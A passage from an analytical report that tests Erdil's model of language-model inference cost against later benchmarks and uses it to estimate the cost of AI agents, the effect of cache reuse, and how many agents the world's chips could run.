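In Erdil's model, a chip's frontier doesn't change once the constants and the decoding method are fixed. In practice, providers keep getting better performance from the same chips. According to NVIDIA, the best throughput for DeepSeek R1 on GB300 racks rose by up to 2.7 times in six months, which cut the cost per token by more than 60%. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software brought a further gain of up to 1.6 times in the next round, in September 2026. Mature chips improve less. Patel and colleagues saw no change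 in four months on a single H200 machine, whose software was already close to its theoretical peak.

Comparisons between chip generations therefore also reflect how good the software was on the day of the test. Estimates of the Vera Rubin's gain in throughput per chip differ widely:

- *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives up to 3.7 times, compared with the GB300.
- vLLM (2026), the blog of a widely used open-source inference program, gives 7.8 times, compared with the GB200 at equal speed per user.
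- The Kimi K3 results from NVIDIA work out at 28 times, compared with the GB300, with both systems delivering at least 50 tokens per second per user.

The hardware alone can't account for the largest of these speedups. For the new hardware, vLLM lists about 2.4 times the GB200's memory bandwidth, 1.7 times its link bandwidth and five times its 4-bit arithmetic. In tests of Kimi K3 and two other models, users got three to five times the GB300's speed with the same number of requests running. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200, so a pass spent entirely on reading memory would run only about 2.4 times as fast. Better software or faster processing of the long inputs must account for the rest.

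Speculative decoding has become more important since 2024. Many newer models use multi-token prediction, in which extra components trained as part of the large model draft the next tokens, so operators don't need a separate draft model. Patel and colleagues report that on GB300 racks at 150 tokens per second, multi-token prediction cuts the cost of DeepSeek R1 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. This 21-fold saving is partly due to the version without drafting probably being near its speed limit. In their tests at 125 tokens per second and above, all the cheapest setups used multi-token prediction.

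Drafting helps less at large batch sizes, where the chips have less spare computing capacity for checking the drafted tokens. It can also help less with mixture-of-experts models, because the drafted tokens may use different experts, which makes the chips read more weights.

### Constants fitted to 111 runs

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the world's Blackwell chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are used for each token. Like Erdil's, its model of inference takes the longer of reading time and arithmetic time, but at first it leaves out communication and assumes that chips reach their rated performance. This version overestimated the results of real runs by a factor of five on average. Epoch AI then fitted three constants to 111 SemiAnalysis runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same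 architecture as K2.6.

| Constant | Erdil | Epoch AI, fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of rated arithmetic speed | 70% | 65% |
| Share of rated memory bandwidth | 75% | 30% |
| Fixed delay per pass | 3.2 to 4.8 ms | 5 ms |

Erdil's delay in this table follows from his formula and the number of layers. Epoch AI doesn't state that number, but its cache size implies it. The cache holds 512 one-byte values per token per layer and takes up about 265 megabytes for 8,500 tokens, which makes 61 layers. At four all-reduces per layer, a pass has 244. Each comes with a 4-microsecond launch and takes 9.0 microseconds among eight linked chips or 15.8 among 72:

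8 chips: 244 · (4 + 9.0) = 3.2 milliseconds

72 chips: 244 · (4 + 15.8) = 4.8 milliseconds

The fitted 5 milliseconds is just above this range, which is good agreement, though some of it may be luck. Epoch AI's figure also covers scheduling and uneven use of the experts, which Erdil doesn't model. Erdil may count too many all-reduces for small groups of chips, since Patel and colleagues count two per layer when an operator slices matrices in the usual way. These errors would partly cancel out.

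Erdil's 75% bandwidth efficiency and Epoch AI's 30% measure different things. Erdil's figure covers only reading from memory, and he counts the time for sending data between chips separately. Epoch AI has no separate term for that time, so its 30% reflects both. In Erdil's setup for Llama 3 70B on seven chips, reading takes 4.1 milliseconds at 75% efficiency and would take 3.1 at the full rated bandwidth, while sending data takes another 2.0. By Epoch AI's definition, the bandwidth efficiency would be 3.1 / (4.1 + 2.0), or about 50%. If that setup is typical, the different definitions explain roughly half of the gap between 75% and 30%. The rest of the gap suggests that real services read memory or exchange data less efficiently than Erdil assumed.

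The fixed delay also has a large effect on Epoch AI's speed estimates. A rack of 72 GB200s could in theory read all of Kimi K2.6's weights in 0.87 milliseconds, which would allow more than 1,100 tokens per second without speculative decoding. At 30% efficiency the reading takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the fixed delay adds 5 more, which reduces the speed to 127 tokens per second. The delay is longer than the reading time, as Erdil argued it would be. The correction is much smaller with large batches, where Epoch AI's estimate for the throughput of a full rack falls only from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

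### DeepSeek-V3 on H100s

The fitted constants can also be used to check Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 of 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens on 54 H100s. At 30% of rated bandwidth, those chips need 12.6 milliseconds to read the weights. Adding the 5-millisecond delay gives about 57 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Speculative decoding would have to double that speed to reach 116. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple decoding throughput at a given batch size, so Erdil's speed looks attainable. However, 54 H100s span seven machines, so communication would probably be slower than in most of the fitted runs.

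In Patel and colleagues' tests, H100s did serve DeepSeek R1 at 116 tokens per second, but the price is less certain. For the H200, which has faster memory, they estimate a cost of at most $2.96 per million output tokens at about 35 tokens per second. Erdil estimates $1.10 at over three times that speed. However, the $2.96 is an upper bound from a benchmark with 8,000-token inputs and no reuse of earlier computation, while Erdil's figure is for short inputs. The benchmark doesn't refute his estimate, but it suggests that typical services are well short of his frontier.

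Racks reach far higher throughput at lower speeds. In July 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company, served 16,384 simultaneous DeepSeek R1 requests on 68 GB200s, producing 6,496 tokens per second per chip and about 27 tokens per second for each user. Erdil's setup produces about 530 tokens per second per H100, so CoreWeave got about twelve times as much from each chip, at less than a quarter of the speed per user.

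### What buyers pay for speed

Most providers sell speeds near the slow end of the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI's spot checks found about 35 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 served by Moonshot, 30 to 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and 50 to 60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The closed models may be much larger than any that Erdil studied. Kimi K2.6 is a fairer comparison because it uses slightly fewer parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot sells it at less than a third of the speed that the buyers in Erdil's model would choose for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s.

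A paid fast mode offers a test of Erdil's α of about 3, his measure of how much buyers value speed, because customers can choose between two speeds of the same model. In February 2026 Anthropic began selling one for Claude Opus 4.6, with about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price, according to Patel and colleagues. The α at which a customer would be indifferent between the two modes is

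α = ln(price multiple) / ln(speed multiple)

The break-even α is ln 6 / ln 2.5 = 2.0 at the lower price and ln 12 / ln 2.5 = 2.7 at the higher one. Only customers with a higher α should buy the fast mode. If every customer had an α of 3, a token at 2.5 times the speed would be worth 15.6 times as much to them, and they would all pay even the twelvefold price. Anthropic sells both modes, which suggests that buyers do not all have an α of 3. More likely, some have an α above about 2 and many have a lower one.

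Competing providers also don't fall on a single frontier of price and speed. In Patel and colleagues' list of DeepSeek R1 services, Crusoe charges $5.40 per million output tokens at 36 tokens per second, and Nebius charges $6 at 167 tokens per second. Nebius is 4.6 times as fast for 11% more per output token, though it stores the weights in 4 bits and charges about 50% more for input. A buyer who valued speed even moderately would choose Nebius, unless the lower precision or something else about the service put them off.

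The same two price lists support Erdil's estimate that output tokens should cost about three times as much as input tokens, with ratios of 3 at Nebius and 4 at Crusoe. But providers' costs may differ by more than their prices. Patel and colleagues' upper bounds on the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 at about Crusoe's speed are $0.23 per million input tokens and $2.96 per million output tokens, a ratio of 13. If that ratio is about right, providers earn a much higher margin on input than on output.

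Falling market prices are weak evidence for or against Erdil's cost model, because buyers can switch to a different language model. He estimates the cost per token of a particular language model. Better chips and software can reduce that cost, but the price of a given level of ability also falls when a smaller model catches up with a larger one. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o cost four to six times less than GPT-4 had at launch. Kimi K2.6 scored close to GPT-5's August 2025 level, and its output cost 7.5 times less than that of GPT-5.5, the stronger OpenAI model of spring 2026. Erdil's equations have no term for this kind of progress, so extrapolating his costs to future AI of equal ability would probably overestimate its cost.

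| Erdil's estimate | Later evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra speed soon becomes very expensive | Five times the speed costs about 61 times as much per token on Vera Rubin | Held |
| Fixed delay of 3.2 to 4.8 ms per pass for 61 layers | 5 ms in Epoch AI's fit | Held |
| Chips sustain 70% of rated arithmetic speed | 65% in Epoch AI's fit | Held |
| Chips sustain 75% of rated memory bandwidth | 30%, including traffic between chips | Not directly testable; probably too high |
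| 25% more speed per chip generation at equal cost | Roughly two to three times from the H100 to Blackwell | Failed |
| DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens/s for $1.10 on H100s | H100s reached the speed; no cost measured under the same conditions | Speed held; price not testable |
| Buyers have an α of about 3 | Fast-mode threshold of 2.0 to 2.7; most services run at 30 to 60 tokens/s | Failed for the typical buyer |
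| Output tokens cost three times as much as input | Price ratios of 3 and 4 at two providers | Held for prices |

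## Long inputs, AI agents and how many can be run

Applying Erdil's model to AI agents is an inference that goes beyond his paper. Epoch AI made the connection when it announced the paper, arguing that human reading speed was an obsolete standard for models that run inside "elaborate agentic loops". An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it writes a short instruction, such as a command to run. A program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step.

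An agent takes its steps in sequence, so serial speed limits how soon it can finish. Its history also grows with every step, so it does most of its work with long inputs. Erdil treats long inputs separately from his main results.

### What a long history costs

Users in a batch share the reading of the weights but not of their KV caches, which the chips must read in full for every new token. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, whose cache takes up 360 kilobytes per token of input. With an input of 100,000 tokens, the reading costs

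100,000 × 360 KB = 36 GB per output token

36 GB × 1,000,000 / 3.3 TB per second = 3.03 chip-hours per million output tokens

3.03 × $2 = $6.06 per million output tokens

The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with seven or more users the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. A larger batch can't reduce the $6.06 cost, but speculative decoding can, because the chips then check several tokens each time they read the cache. At the 75% of rated bandwidth that Erdil assumes elsewhere, the cost would be $8.08.

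For DeepSeek-V3, whose cache takes up about 60 kilobytes per token, the same calculation gives 6 gigabytes and about $1. The difference comes from how the two models store earlier tokens. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. In the original design, each head stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key that determines how relevant the token is and a value that holds the information to pass on. In grouped-query attention, g heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache g times smaller. Mistral Large 2 uses groups of 12 heads. Without grouping, its 100,000-token cache would be 432 gigabytes, and reading it would cost $73 per million output tokens.

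Sharing also gives the chips more work to do with each number they read. Every head in the group performs one multiplication and one addition with it, so if a number occupies p bytes,

operations per byte read = 2g / p

An H100 can perform about 303 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. With two-byte numbers, attention uses at most 0.3% of that capacity if each query head has its own keys and values, and 4% if groups of 12 query heads share them. Batching doesn't help, because adding users increases the operations and the bytes read by the same proportion. Erdil estimates that overcoming this memory bottleneck would take groups of around 100, compression of the cache, or a different kind of attention.

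DeepSeek-V3 uses a different kind of attention, called multi-head latent attention. For each token and layer, it stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, the latent, which all heads share. Over 61 layers at two bytes per number, this takes 62 kilobytes per token, matching Erdil's figure. The heads work directly on the latent, which is four times as long as an ordinary key, so attention takes about four times as much arithmetic. Each of the 128 heads performs four operations per stored number, two using it as part of the key and two using it as part of the value. That is 256 operations per byte read, close to the 303 that an H100 can perform.

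Arithmetic therefore costs almost as much as reading. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, the arithmetic for attention over 100,000 tokens costs $0.89 per million output tokens. Speculative decoding doesn't reduce this, so $1 is close to the minimum for DeepSeek-V3 on this hardware unless the arithmetic uses fewer bits. The $6.06 figure for Mistral Large 2, by contrast, is not a strict minimum.

### The cost of an agent-hour

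In Erdil's economical setup for DeepSeek-V3, 54 H100s generate 247 streams of text at 116 tokens per second each. At $2 per chip-hour, one stream costs

54 × $2 / 247 = $0.44 per hour

A chain of a million tokens, each depending on the last, would take 2.4 hours to generate. At Erdil's printed price of $1.10 per million tokens, an agent that wrote without pause would therefore cost about $0.46 per hour with short inputs. With a history of 100,000 tokens, attention adds about another dollar per million tokens, which raises the cost to roughly $0.90 per hour if the operator adds enough chips to maintain the speed.

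An operator can instead run fewer agents faster. Erdil's fastest setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 14 chips to generate a single stream at 215 tokens per second. The 54 chips could then run three agents rather than 247. Each would write its million tokens in 1.3 hours, but those tokens would cost $36 rather than about $1.

If cost per token rises as speed to the power β, then for a fixed set of chips

number of agents ∝ 1 / speed^(1 + β)

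The extra 1 appears because a faster agent uses more tokens per second, and each token also costs more. The exponent measured on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin is about 2.5, so doubling every agent's speed cuts the number of agents that can be run by a factor of 11.

Some forecasts assume that many copies of an AI will run at high speed. One is the *Compute Forecast* that accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published on 3 April, two months before Erdil's paper. In the forecast, a leading company can use 6% of its computing resources to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words per second. At 1.33 tokens per word, that is 665 tokens per second, three times Erdil's H100 ceiling for DeepSeek-V3. The ceiling doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast assumes mostly specialized inference chips and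 much more efficient algorithms.

### Reusing the cache

Erdil's model has no term for reusing a cache from one request to the next, which matters a great deal for agents. An agent sends its entire history back to the model at each step, but only the latest result is new. If the operator kept the cache from the previous step, the chips can skip most of the prefill.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this pattern. The benchmark replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The published recordings omit the prompts and code but keep the length and timing of each request, the parts that repeat, and the branches where an agent starts helper agents (SemiAnalysis, *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*).

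In the benchmark's runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer and larger model than V3, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413. Without reuse, the chips would have to process 213 input tokens per output token at these medians. The benchmark's sessions allow more than 95% reuse, which lowers the ratio to about 11.

Even then, the input can cost more than the output. At 116 tokens per second, an agent that wrote nonstop, at 413 tokens per step, would take about 1,000 steps per hour and, with 95% reuse, process about 4.5 million new input tokens. At a third of the output price, which is Erdil's ratio, these would cost $1.60, more than three times the $0.45 for the output. Medians make this calculation crude, and a real agent would take fewer steps because it has to wait for its tools. Still, the cost of decoding alone is clearly too low an estimate of what an agent costs.

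Reuse also takes up memory. While an agent waits for a tool, its cache occupies memory without the chips reading it. Erdil's argument that fast services on H100s have memory to spare doesn't cover these idle caches. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, an eight-chip B300 machine had room for about 43 million tokens of cache. With 384 sessions running at once, 91% of the input was already in the chips' own memory. A B200 machine had room for 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions, only 73% of the input was in the chips' memory, and nearly 20% came from the host computer's slower memory. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the weights take up the same space on both machines, so it has almost twice as much left for caches.

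When software sends a session to a chip that doesn't hold its cache, most of the saving disappears. In one test of the model MiniMax M3, where each group of chips kept a private cache, the system reused 29% of the input, although 96% was reusable.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

In *Train once, deploy many*, an essay Epoch AI published three months before the inference paper, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that doubling the computing power available for AI would more than double its output. A developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies. With twice the chips, it can run twice as many copies and also train a model that is more efficient to run. They note that companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs but need only a few dozen to run one instance.

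Erdil's later estimate for DeepSeek-V3 implies that a cluster of 20,000 H100s could run about 91,000 agents at once, each generating 116 tokens per second. The cluster would hold 370 instances of the model, each using 54 chips. All those copies might not double the economic value, because customers may pay less for each agent's work as the number of agents grows. The basic argument sets aside this effect on prices.

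In May 2026, Epoch AI applied its fitted model of Kimi K2.6 to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch set a minimum speed of 35 tokens per second per user and assumed 1,000 output tokens per request. The last column below is total output divided by 35, which gives the maximum number of simultaneous streams.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
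| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

An input 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40, partly because the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length. But Epoch AI assumes that every request is a single exchange, so the chips process the whole input from scratch. An agent that reuses 95% of its input avoids most of that work, so the estimate of 500 million is probably too low for well-run coding agents.

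Epoch AI estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as staff at Meta or Apple. That gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, which today's Blackwell chips would struggle to supply with the longest inputs. Epoch AI estimated that supply for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold per year. Demand seems to grow about tenfold per year, judging by the total tokens that Google and other providers process. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year. The growth rate for demand is less reliable than the one for supply, because many of the extra tokens may come from small, cheap models.

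Epoch AI made a longer-range estimate in autumn 2026. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips. They convert these into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run, counting one continuously running session as an agent. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones.

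The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since agents can work all 168 hours of a week, the 1.9 billion would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. These figures assume that all the hardware runs agents, including chips that companies would use for training, and slow data center construction could delay reaching these numbers.

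Li and Bye also calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If this calculation is based on the 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, customers would pay about $50 per agent-hour, over a hundred times the cost of a DeepSeek-V3 stream with short inputs. Model size, long inputs and profit margins could contribute to this gap. If leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so the supply of hardware could exceed demand. In May, Epoch AI had considered a shortage likely.

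Counting arithmetic capacity alone understates how quickly supply is growing. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This is consistent with Erdil's argument that arithmetic is rarely the bottleneck. The 4.6-fold growth is faster than the 3.4-fold growth in the May estimate, but less than half the estimated growth in demand.

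### Limits other than tokens

Running another hundred million agents may add little if they can't do a job reliably. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes tests of whether an agent can complete a task correctly from tests of whether the hardware can serve the agent's requests. Erdil's model covers only serving. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

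Agents may also need more tokens for each task. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled about 21,000 posted prices and found that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer, used more tokens. Stewart reports that Roodman and Emberson found the cost of a fixed level of performance fell much faster, about 13-fold per year. Because these estimates differ so much, the number of agents that can be run on today's models is a poor guide to how much work a future budget will buy.

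Generating tokens faster helps less when an agent has to wait for tools. Writing 413 tokens takes 3.6 seconds at 116 tokens per second and 1.9 seconds at 215. If the agent then waits ten seconds for a program to finish, the faster setting shortens the whole step by 12% but costs over 30 times as much per token. Agents that operate ordinary desktop software are no faster than people, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). They succeed about as often as people, but take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps and have to wait for menus and windows to load.

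But these delays limit each agent's speed more than they limit how many agents can run. While one agent waits, the chips can generate tokens for another, as long as there is somewhere to store the waiting agent's cache. An operator whose agents spend most of their time waiting should therefore choose the slow, cheap end of Erdil's frontier and run more of them. Speed matters more for long stretches of reasoning or writing without tools. In the same analysis of digital employees, an agent's estimated output of code and documents is 10 to 100 times a person's. But cheap tokens and parallel work make up for poor reliability only if checking the results costs much less than doing the work.
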